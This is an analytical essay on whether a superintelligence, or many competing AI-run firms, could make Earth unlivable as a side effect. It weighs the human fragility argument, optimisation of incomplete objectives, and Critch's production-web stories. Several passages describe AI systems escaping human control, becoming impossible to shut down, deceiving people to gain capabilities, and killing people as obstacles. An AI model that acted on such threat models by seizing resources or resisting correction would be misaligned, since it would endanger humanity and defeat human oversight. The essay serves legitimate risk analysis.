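# Human Fragility and the Environment: Could a Superintelligence Make Earth Unlivable as a Side Effect?

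## What is claimed, and what it assumes

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argue that advanced machines could make Earth unlivable as a by-product of work that has nothing to do with people. For example, AI systems with goals that concern output might run an entire industry of mines, power plants, chip factories, data centres, and the plants that build more of each. Nearly all the energy the machines used would eventually become heat. Earth can shed this heat only by radiating it to space, and its surface must be warmer to radiate more. If the industry kept doubling, the surface would keep warming until sweating could no longer cool a human body across most of the planet. The machines would tolerate the heat, and the AI systems' goals would give them no reason to stop.

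Besides producing heat, an industry could shade the ground, pollute the water or alter the air. Any of these could cause mass death, in which most people die but the survivors might rebuild, without causing extinction, in which every human dies. Part of the disagreement about AI and the human habitat is about that difference.

### Killing as an end, as a means and as a side effect

An AI system might kill people because their deaths are its goal, either because a person gave it that goal or because of a fault in training. It might also kill people because they stand in the way of another goal. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns against building AI smarter than people. In *But why would the AI kill us*, he gives the example of people who have built one superintelligent AI and could build another. The second might be a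 real rival, so the first has a reason to get rid of the builders. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All* gives a cruder example, in which an AI ordered to stop humans from making war seizes biological laboratories and wipes out humanity to carry out the order.

The deaths could instead be a side effect, meaning a result of an action that is neither its aim nor a chosen means to it. Soares imagines an AI that encloses the sun in a shell of energy collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Earth freezes, killing people the AI never acted against directly. Deaths caused by the industry that overheats Earth would also be side effects, and the question of an unlivable Earth concerns only deaths of this kind.

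Some cases are harder to classify. Soares also imagines an AI that burns all living things for fuel, including people. This AI does use human bodies, but the deaths themselves don't help it, because a body yields the same energy whether the person is alive or dead. The deaths therefore count as a side effect under the definition above, though few would call them an accident. The cases in which machines change only people's surroundings are clearer.

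Deliberate killing and death as a side effect require different evidence. An AI with nothing to fear from people would have no reason to remove them as rivals, but its power plants could still overheat the planet. Proof that no industry could heat Earth that much would not change the danger of deliberate killing. Soares calls the outcome "overdetermined" because he thinks several routes lead to it independently. That is a good reason to examine each route separately, since a case with many routes can look strong even when one of them is weak.

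### Power rather than malice

A superintelligence is an AI system "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 1998 and later writers have mostly kept. No such system exists yet, and intelligence alone would not be enough to wreck a planet. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans*, a September 2026 commentary by a professor in Sydney, makes this point about Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI built to make paperclips that turns all available matter, including humans and planets, into paperclips. According to the commentary, the story "confuses intelligence with power". Paperclip factories need planning permission, opponents would go to court, and protesters would stand in front of the bulldozers, much as people already resist new data centres.

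The complaint is right that the argument requires an AI with power over the planet. An AI that people can switch off will not overheat the planet, even if its goals take little account of them. An AI with that power could overheat it without malice, because a power plant gives off the same heat whatever its operator intends.

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced the term *prepotent* in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would transform Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people then alive could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try. Turning the transformation into a different one does not count as stopping it.

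A prepotent AI need not be superintelligent. Critch and Krueger name several abilities that might each be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can react, or persuading nations to hand over control. They compare fast copying to a virus that takes apart a large animal's cells for material. The virus is not cleverer than its host in any useful sense, but it only has to get past the immune system, and its copying then kills the host as a side effect. A prepotent AI also need not be a single machine. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether these cooperate or compete, so a whole economy of AI-run firms could be prepotent even if no single firm is.

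Critch and Krueger make the modest claim that it is probably physically possible for an AI to gain that much power, since there is no reason evolution would have made humans the best possible controllers of their surroundings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, went further in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he sketched a route that bypasses planning offices. An AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the vials that come back. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones, and about a week later the AI has tools that work far faster than human hands. Yudkowsky described the scenario as "strictly something I am thinking of". Prepotence remains an assumption for readers who don't already grant a great deal about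 what intelligence can achieve, and they won't accept the scenario as an answer to the objection about bulldozers.

Critch and Krueger use *unsurvivable* only for conditions that the human species cannot survive and for AI systems that bring them about. An AI can become prepotent, or unsurvivable, long after people have put it to work. With the overheating industry, people could probably shut it down for some years, then only influence where and how it builds, and eventually they would die out whatever they did. Critch and Krueger also mention, but set aside, an in-between case called extinctive AI, where people could save themselves at every step but never do. On a planet that warms over decades, this case may be hard to distinguish from unsurvivable AI.

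### Goals and resources

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that high capability is compatible with almost any goal. A system able to plan a thousand factories could use them to make medicines or paperclips, and getting better at planning would not change which it made. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in a public question session that a designed AI, unlike an evolved creature, "can in principle have any drives or goals" (reproduced in Tegmark 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). The LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that humans share one brain architecture, while "artificial intelligence" covers a vastly larger space of designs, too large for any general statement about what an AI will want. The thesis allows for an indifferent AI, one whose goals give human survival no weight, but it does not make such an AI likely. Developers train today's systems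 on human writing and on human ratings of their answers, so the resulting goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. How far this training carries over to much more capable systems is disputed.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and matter. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that makes paperclips have different goals, but both would do better with another power plant. In the same session, a biologist objected to Hawking that living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection shaped them to reproduce, and an AI has no such past. Hawking agreed that it has no such past but replied, crediting the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that a very intelligent AI would probably come to seek survival and more resources as a step towards whatever goal it had. The reasoning is strongest for open-ended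 goals. An AI told to build one bridge and then stop can use only so much steel, although a cautious one might stockpile more in case the bridge falls down. The reasoning also assumes that the system plans towards goals, which is why Critch and Krueger avoid relying on it.

If, as Yudkowsky warns, nobody can say in general what AIs will want, the argument needs a reason why so many of them would end up wanting Earth's energy. Instrumental convergence is meant to supply that reason. Without it, orthogonality implies only that a very wide range of AIs is possible, many of which might never build anything large.

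### How the idea developed

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, traces the study of AI's threat to human existence back to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "take control" at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it. The bankruptcy is a side effect of the factory's programmed goal, though it harms only one businessman.

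Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter raised the scale to the solar system. He argued that an AI with molecular machines could rearrange all the matter in it, and that this would be fatal unless the AI took the effect on living things into account. The chapter is the source of the often-repeated line that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but that human bodies are made of atoms it could use for something else. (The line usually circulates as "does not hate you, nor does it love you".) The line is about people as raw material, and their habitat would be destroyed only as part of the rearrangement of all matter.

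Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard philosophical form, with orthogonality and instrumental convergence as named theses, and argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. A year later Hawking gave the example closest to an unlivable Earth. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he wrote, and he asked readers to imagine themselves in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood a valley with an anthill in it. They bear the ants no ill will and have no use for them, but the ants drown because the project changes the place where they live. The example doesn't extend to extinction, however. Dams have flooded many anthills, yet ants are still among the most common animals on Earth, and they would die out only if the water reached everywhere they can live.

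Critch and Krueger's 2020 report shifted attention from the AI's mind to the planet's condition. They wrote about prepotence rather than superintelligence, and argued that most ways of transforming Earth would make it unlivable for people, which they called the human fragility argument. MIRI's researchers continued to start from superintelligence. In *The Problem* (2024), they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book-length case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares summarized the argument in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

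In September 2026 the general press began to cover the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what their builders intend, publicly agreed about the danger. The New Indian Express reported in *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) that he put the risk of AI killing all humans over the next decade at more than 10 percent. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* adds that he rated the risk from current models as low and was worried about superintelligence.

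Hubinger's figure covers every route to extinction, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from damage to the habitat. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, called such figures wild guesses, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Axios names two broad paths to catastrophe, people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, and illustrates them with pathogens, cyberattacks and seizures of power. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all* describes an AI that kills people as a means to its goal, because they are an obstacle. Side effects appear mainly as images. The American Conservative uses an anthill on a building site, and a CNA article uses the paperclips, which it ranks as the fourth most likely of five scenarios.

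### Four positions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an indifferent superintelligence would make Earth unlivable, because projects on the scale it could undertake would destroy something people need to live. Another view, suggested by Critch and Krueger's work, is that the greater danger comes from many competing AI-run industries that together ruin the human habitat without any person or machine deciding to. Some analysts disagree with both views and argue that extinction could not happen by accident, because people are so numerous, scattered and adaptable that killing everyone would take a deliberate and sustained effort. Others accept that a superintelligence would have the power to end human life but expect it to spare people, because keeping them alive would take only a tiny share of its resources.

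## The case that an indifferent superintelligence would make Earth unlivable

Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent AI would probably make Earth unlivable whatever its goals were, unless people worked to prevent it, because humans could survive in few of the planet's possible future states. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion by considering how a goal-driven system would use resources. Their argument needs stronger assumptions about the AI, but it does not treat the planet's future as a matter of chance.

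### The human fragility argument

People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Critch and Krueger list oxygen in the air, liquid water, air and water free of noxious compounds, suitable radiation levels, air pressure and temperature, and a supply of complex digestible food. A large enough change in any of these would kill everyone. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only if other machines keep them alive. An industry that overheated or corroded its own machines would slow down and stop. If its machines can tolerate conditions that people cannot, such damage would not slow the industry before people died.

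Critch and Krueger accept that the first changes a prepotent AI made might not be fatal, even though nobody could reverse them. They expect many kinds of change to become fatal if they keep compounding, and they think the past century has made clear that human activity could destroy the species as a side effect. Industry run by AI would cause more kinds of change, and cause them faster.

Critch and Krueger also concede that any particular route to an unsurvivable planet is unlikely, but they argue that the chance of at least one occurring is much higher, since breaking a single condition for survival is enough. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance. The chance that none happens is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, which leaves about a 65 percent chance that at least one does. But if all ten depend on one event, such as the AI's industry growing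 past a certain size, they happen together or not at all, and the combined chance stays near 10 percent. Overheating, water shortage and crop failure could easily share a cause. Critch and Krueger do not estimate how independent the routes are.

They conclude that most potential future states of Earth are unsurvivable, so deploying a prepotent AI "absent any effort to render it safe to humanity" would probably produce one of them. They argue that people should expect to die on an Earth remade by an arbitrarily generated AI, just as someone who landed on a randomly chosen planet would expect to die there.

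*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar claim, but only about the states that a superintelligence might try to produce. It holds that most of those are incompatible with human life, and adds that not knowing the details is no reason to think a good outcome is as likely as a bad one. Soares made the claim more loosely in an interview (The Great Simplification, *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025), saying that "most transformations of the world aren't survivable" because the habitable zone for humans is so narrow.

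### Whether the outcome is a random draw

Saying that "most" states are unsurvivable requires a way of weighting states, which mathematicians call a measure. The most obvious measure counts every possible arrangement of Earth's atoms equally. Almost none of those arrangements contain people, but almost none contain solar panels, computer chips or the AI itself either. An AI that turns matter into working factories would be producing one of these rare arrangements, so the rarity of human life among all arrangements is little evidence of its rarity among the ones an AI would bring about.

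Counting physical conditions such as temperature and air pressure makes more sense, but then the answer depends on how far the AI changes them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people could survive any average temperature within 10 degrees of today's. If the AI is equally likely to leave the average anywhere within 200 degrees of today's, people survive in 5 percent of cases. If the range is 20 degrees instead, they survive in half. The survival rate differs tenfold even though people are equally fragile in both calculations.

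The number of conditions also matters. If each of seven conditions independently had a 50% chance of remaining survivable, people would survive in only 1 case out of 128. This is the most persuasive part of Critch and Krueger's argument, because no single change has to be enormous. But the argument does require the AI to disturb many conditions, and an AI might have no reason to change some of them. Few industrial projects, for example, would require a different air pressure across the whole planet.

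The comparison with a planet also leaves out the starting point. A new planet forms from gas and dust, and nothing about the process favours conditions that suit people. An AI would start from an Earth where people already live, and whatever it left alone would stay suitable for them. Critch and Krueger measure prepotence against the transformation humanity has already made, and billions of people live on the transformed planet. The people who cleared the forests and built the cities needed to go on breathing, and an AI would not, so the example is limited, but it does show that a change can be very large without being fatal. The starting point would become irrelevant if change continued in one direction. A drift of a tenth of a degree a year would cross a 10-degree margin in a century, while changes that partly cancel out might never cross it.

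People also choose which AI systems to build and use. A developer who saw a system poison its surroundings in a trial would not deploy it, so the systems in use are not a fair sample of all possible systems. Developers can reject a system only if its faults show up in time, and Critch and Krueger list failing to recognise that a system is misaligned as one way developers could go wrong. Still, because developers select systems, a conclusion about an "arbitrarily generated" AI applies directly only to an AI that nobody tried to make safe. Today's developers make some effort, but how much would be enough is an open question.

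Critch and Krueger write that the danger depends on "the distribution from which the prepotent AI technology would be drawn", which in turn depends on how much coordinated work people put into safety. They decline to estimate the risk. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which predicts catastrophic failures in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, but they also cite research on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that good managers can run hazardous systems for decades without incident. They ask whether anyone could keep up such a record indefinitely, and why anyone would try when people could build useful AI that is not prepotent. Without "a rigorous theory of global human safety", they say, it is hard to tell how dangerous any particular system would be.

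The fragility argument therefore gives a good reason not to assume that people would survive, but it does not by itself show that they probably would not. Showing that requires a reason why the changes would keep moving in a direction that harms people. *the convergent dynamic we missed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes one. It argues that an advanced AI's planning leads to ever more computing hardware, and that machines need conditions outside the ranges people can survive. The post concludes that human extinction would necessarily follow, but a tendency to build hardware is far from enough to establish that. A more careful version of the idea comes from the mathematics of optimisation.

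### Optimisation uses up what the objective omits

In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can change will often push the others to extreme values. The objective doesn't penalize those extremes, so the system can accept them for even a small improvement in its score. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution terrible.

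Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this is certain to happen. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person can describe only some of the attributes to a robot. The robot then increases a score that depends only on those attributes until the score approaches its highest possible value, or forever if there is no highest value.

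Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose clean air is missing from the score and is still above its floor. The robot could then lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise something that does count, and get a higher score, so the state was not final.

A person might still accept a low value for one attribute in exchange for gains in others, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their main theorem concerns the person's total well-being. It assumes that, for every level of well-being, the possible states at least that good form a bounded region (in the paper's term, a compact set), so that a large enough move in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Under this assumption, optimising any score with a missing attribute eventually brings well-being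 down to any given level or below, provided the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. Because this holds for every level, the result can be arbitrarily bad if the floors are low enough. Conversely, if the region is unbounded for some level, there is an incomplete score that a robot could maximise while well-being kept returning to that level or better.

The proof extends the earlier reasoning to the highest-scoring state among those that are good enough for the person. Even from there, the robot can raise the score by lowering an attribute the score omits and using the freed room to raise one it includes. The highest-scoring state overall is therefore not good enough for the person, and a robot that optimises all the way must leave the good-enough states.

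The region is bounded mainly because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the well-being added by a little more of an attribute, divided by the room it takes up, falls towards zero as the attribute grows. They also require that the attributes contribute separately to well-being and to the constraint, and that each always takes up at least some minimum room. Most things people want have diminishing returns. For example, a tenth car adds little to anyone's life, but people would give up almost anything to keep the last of the breathable air.

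The paper illustrates the result with a content feed whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the feed is scored only on revenue and engagement quality, total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly. Scoring it on any other pair of the four also ends in a loss. The early rise is worrying because someone who saw only that stage would conclude that the score worked.

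The same thing happens in a simple example with invented numbers, whose steps follow the theorem. Suppose an AI controls 100 units of energy and can spend each unit on producing goods or on cleaning the air. Its score is the number of units it spends on goods. People want both goods and clean air, so let the value to them be the units spent on goods multiplied by the units spent on cleaning the air.

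| Energy for goods (the AI's score) | Energy for clean air | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 95 | 5 | 475 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

The AI makes people better off from 20 to 50 units and worse off beyond 50, but its score rises at the same rate throughout. If people suffocate with fewer than 5 units of cleaning, the AI crosses that lethal threshold within its last few steps, with no change in how its score rises.

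The theorem leads to an unlivable Earth only if the missing attributes can fall below what people need to live. Suppose natural winds keep air quality from falling below the equivalent of 30 units of cleaning, and the rest of the arithmetic is unchanged. The AI then stops at 70 units for goods, people get a value of 2,100, and they are better off than at the start. But the conditions Critch and Krueger list, such as oxygen, water and temperature, have no natural floor that would protect people from a powerful enough industry.

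### Where the assumptions may fail

The model assumes that all attributes compete for the same space. In reality, some things people need are also useful to industry, and an AI would preserve those for its own purposes. Chip factories need very clean air, for example, but only indoors, where filters provide it, and no factory needs crops. People might also be worth keeping as workers or trading partners. But a central point of Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* adds that although two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, this does not guarantee that the weaker party's labour is worth more than the land it lives on. Both replies assume that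 machines can already do everything people do. Before that stage, an AI that destroyed the human habitat would destroy its own workforce.

The model also assumes that the score leaves some attributes out completely. A system trained on human writing has encountered nearly everything people care about, and its goals might give many of those things at least a little weight. It is less clear whether a little weight would be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final goal that its designers want. The score gives a large reward for the final goal but mistakenly gives a small one for the intermediate goal too. Moving on commits the agent to a very long time in a third state, so the agent earns more on average by staying where it is and never pursues the final goal, even though the score rewards it. The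 example shows that small errors can have large effects, though the same error could be harmless with different rewards and delays.

The argument also assumes that the AI keeps optimising to the limit. If the AI's goal in the energy example were to produce exactly 60 units of goods and then stop, people would get 60 times 40, or 2,400, and would have benefited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises to protect against badly specified goals. Real systems also stop short because of errors, costs and competing aims. The theorem describes where the process leads if it continues, but doesn't estimate how long that takes.

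Finally, the theorem assumes that the robot's score never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do much better if they revise it. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and either switch the robot off or give it a new score built around the attributes they currently care about most. Each step can leave people better off if the robot does not waste resources or change the world too much between checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that a robot that can hold the missing attributes constant does no such damage, though they consider this hard to achieve when nobody knows the full list.

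Many everyday failures stay small because people revise the objective. A company that pollutes a river faces complaints, then fines, then a new law. The theorem is a poor model of a world in which this still works. It is a much better model if the AI is prepotent, because people then cannot stop the transformation, and it may happen faster than they can respond even while they can still influence it. The conclusion that Earth would become unlivable thus depends on the AI having both an incomplete goal and too much power for people to correct it. If people can correct the AI, an incomplete goal makes it a nuisance, as the content feeds have been so far.

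### Growth up to the machines' limits

The theorem does not show that an AI would use up Earth in particular. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI would, because instrumental convergence means most AIs would have a use for more resources, and Earth's are the nearest. Even an AI that cared only about software would need hardware to run it. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, another page of the book's companion, compares this to mining. Humans evolved above ground and have few instincts about what lies a hundred metres below, but they dug enormous pits because many things they want require metal.

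An indifferent AI could have reason to use Earth's resources even though space holds vastly more energy and matter. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that such an AI does not have to choose between the two. It would weigh the value of Earth's resources against the effort of collecting them, regardless of how much exists elsewhere. In the energy example, an AI that receives another 100 units from space still gets its highest score by spending all 200 units on goods and none on the air. More resources elsewhere protect people only if the AI places some value on people, or if collecting Earth's resources uses more than it yields.

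The energy stored in living things, Soares's example of a resource, is fairly small. He estimates from memory that burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for ten days. An AI in a great hurry might want that energy, but one that planned for centuries would gain far more by covering the ground with solar collectors, which would kill the plants beneath them by blocking their light. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks an AI might well spare people because doing so would take so few resources, commented under the post that climate damage from rapid industrialisation is a more important and more plausible threat than a shell around the sun.

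The book's companion covers industrial damage more fully. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI starts on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers until the water boils away. Water boils at 100 °C at ordinary air pressure, so the heat would kill everyone long before the oceans boiled, while machines with suitable components could keep running. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI could turn Earth's matter into probes for other stars, and that holding back would delay it while distant galaxies steadily move out of reach.

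Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be in danger even if the AI moved its industry into space early on. It would then have reason to surround the sun with collectors, and little sunlight would reach Earth. The collectors could leave a gap that followed Earth around its orbit, but objects closer to the sun naturally orbit faster than Earth, so keeping the gap in place would take deliberate work. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would "cook Earth" unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. An AI that took neither precaution could therefore leave the planet too cold or too hot, depending on its engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that preserving Earth is probably possible, but they argue that it would require effort an indifferent AI has no reason to make.

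The argument is that if the AI always has a use for more energy, it will build until something physical stops it. People die if conditions become deadly to them before that point. A loss of oxygen would clearly kill people before it stopped the machines, because most machines need none and many would rust less without it. The same is plausible for heat, since ordinary computer chips run at temperatures that would kill a person. Radiation is a less clear case because it damages electronics as well as living cells.

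Another limit might come first, however. Machines can work in hot surroundings, but cooling them gets harder as the surroundings warm, so an AI might start building elsewhere while Earth was still survivable. A shortage of some material could also halt construction. Humans could therefore survive an AI that expands until something limits it, if the difficulty of cooling limits it early enough. That depends on how much energy it takes to heat the planet to a lethal temperature, which no argument about the AI's goals can settle.

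The reasoning also requires an AI that always has a use for more energy, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares defend in *Can the AI be satisfied*. A person needs only so much oxygen, but their desire for a better world has no natural limit. An AI with many goals would want everything it could reach if even one of those goals were unlimited. Even a goal that looks finished can absorb more effort. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could keep using energy to become more certain that the car was red and to build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue.

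The car example shows that an AI could always find a use for more energy, but not that it would. An AI might regard a tiny gain in certainty as not worth any effort. Soares accepted in Clearer Thinking that people could build AIs without ambition, but said that companies don't want to, because a lazy AI earns them nothing. He said that when chatbots have turned down work because they did not feel like it, their makers quickly trained the habit out of them. These commercial incentives are a fair reason to expect an AI that works hard at the tasks people give it, but that is still some way from an AI that never stops wanting more.

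Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments does not assume an AI with unlimited goals. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems' worth of resources would still start on Earth, because using up what was nearby would be the most direct way to reach the rest, and people would die from "being at ground zero". They compare this with the two species of chimpanzee, both endangered because humans wanted the land and wood in their forests, although many people care about them and almost nobody wants them dead. The argument extends the danger to AIs with large but limited projects, though not to an AI that needed only a few power plants. The danger also depends on speed, since an AI that was willing to expand slowly could do so with much less damage at the start.

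They are very confident in the overall conclusion. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the most likely outcome is that a smarter-than-human AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end", although they add that the book's title does not express complete certainty. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent if governments do not act soon. That figure covers deliberate killing as well as side effects, and it factors in a judgment that the AI would not care about people.

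Soares does not defend that judgment in his 2023 post, which is about what a completely indifferent AI would do. When commenters pressed him on whether an AI might care a little, he acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that he had not argued the point there. He offered only two search terms for curious readers and his opinion that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it share human values.

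## The case that competing automated industries would do it with no one deciding to

Yudkowsky and Soares start from a superintelligence that always has a use for more energy. Andrew Critch has developed a different scenario, in which many firms run by business software compete and together ruin the human habitat. No firm needs to be superintelligent or to aim at anything beyond producing more and staying in business.

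### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) makes the case mostly through stories. In the main one, software companies start selling "management assistants", programs that read a firm's accounts, schedules and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff and even settle quarrels without them. Firms that keep human managers react more slowly and lose business, so nearly every industry automates.

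The most automated firms then begin to trade mainly with each other. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities can supply everything a new kind of robotic manufacturer needs, and the manufacturer can build almost anything they need in return. Critch calls this network the production web. Once it can run without outside input, human workers are slower and more expensive than the alternatives, and most leave within a few years with generous retirement packages.

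Few people object, because goods have become very cheap. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with little to audit. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer have to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines don't, gradually run out.

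Critch retells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up. In the fastest, software agents that broker deals for a digital currency take over much of the economy within about a year. Some of these agents then cover the planet with factories that build more factories, and they fortify their territory in case of war with each other. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become six in a day and about 60 million in ten days, so a shortage of materials or energy would slow the growth almost immediately. Critch takes no position on how fast events could move in reality.

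People die in every version of the scenario, whichever jobs are automated first. Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off catches up, but the group still arrives. In the production web, the pressure to produce more cheaply keeps the process going. If regulators closed one firm, or its owners made it more careful, a competitor would take over its business. Critch therefore thinks it is probably necessary both to weaken the competitive pressure and to give each AI a strong preference for human survival. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, recommends in a comment posted as tkgilbert looking at whether a market has monopolies, unions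 or captured regulators, rather than at what particular firms might do.

Critch's stories describe how people lose control in much more detail than how they die. They cover the destruction of the habitat in a single sentence and don't explain what would consume the oxygen or how much industry that would require. The firms' owners need oxygen too, so if every firm's AI faithfully did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders could tell their AIs to negotiate a limit on the damage. But in the stories, the firms' real goals come from training on what made businesses productive, and nobody can read those goals, so part of the problem is that the AIs are not faithful. The rest must come from owners who would all prefer a limit but fail to agree on one.

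### Farmland and solar panels

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe in more detail how people might die. They sort possible catastrophes by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and give an example of each kind. In their example of an unintentional catastrophe, language models handle most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, and more and more countries grant them legal rights. Some countries eventually let them run for office. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost all paid work. They also become the main buyers of goods and the majority of voters.

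In more and more regions, landowners then earn more by covering their fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines than by farming. Food runs short. Pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines also rises in some places. People protest, but they have no money or votes. Once farming has been abandoned worldwide, most of the people still alive die within a few years from starvation or other side effects.

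Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Not all of the deaths in it are side effects, because the robots kill some violent protesters "as pests". Humanity also may not go extinct, since they define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and the scenario ends with the deaths of "most remaining humans".

The loss of farmland depends on people being poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field's crops sell for $1,000 a year and solar panels on it would earn $3,000. The owner installs panels, and as other owners do the same, food becomes scarce. If hungry people have money, food prices rise until a field's crops would sell for more than $3,000, and owners stop converting farmland before people starve. If robots have taken nearly all the paid work and people have no other income, they can't pay enough for food to make farming more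 profitable than solar panels. A share in the robots' earnings would be enough to prevent this famine, even without restrictions on land use.

### Costs that fall on someone else

Pollution works differently, because polluters don't have to outbid the people they harm. Economists call it an *externality*, a cost that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. A factory saves money by not filtering its poisonous smoke, and the smoke harms its neighbours' health.

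Firms may pollute even when all of them would prefer clean air. Suppose ten firms share a valley, and each can buy a filter for $5 million. A firm without a filter does $1 million of damage to the staff and property of each of the ten, including itself. Each firm pays $5 million if all ten buy filters, but suffers $10 million of damage if none does. Yet whatever the others do, a firm that goes without a filter saves $5 million and adds only $1 million to its own losses, so every firm has a reason not to buy one. All ten would gain from a rule that made filters compulsory.

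Now suppose that machines run all ten firms and the smoke does not affect them. People in the valley suffer the same damage as before, but a firm that goes without a filter saves $5 million and loses nothing. A rule requiring filters would cost every firm $5 million, so no firm has a reason to support one, and any pressure for it would have to come from people.

Competition adds to the problem because a firm that pays to limit its damage has less to invest. Suppose careless firms double in size every year, while a careful firm spends a tenth of its yearly growth on preventing damage. After ten years, the careful firm is about 60 percent as large as a careless one that started at the same size. If prevention takes half of its growth, it is only about 6 percent as large. The careful firm always shrinks relative to the careless ones, but it can remain a major part of the economy for a long time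 if prevention is cheap. The pressure that Critch describes is therefore strong only when protecting people is expensive or when growth continues for a very long time. But even a large careful firm does not remove the careless firms' pollution.

Critch and Krueger compare the production of dangerous AI to carbon emissions, which countries continue, each in its own economic interest, despite the combined danger. They also quote Jason Matheny's 2007 argument that extinction risks are market failures because an individual who pays to reduce them gets no noticeable benefit.

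They use a thought experiment about people to show how speed could make such failures worse. Ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than they can today. Science and diplomacy might advance wonderfully. But if the parts of the economy that produce pollution sped up most, the environment could be destroyed very quickly, even though nobody had strange goals or wanted to harm anyone.

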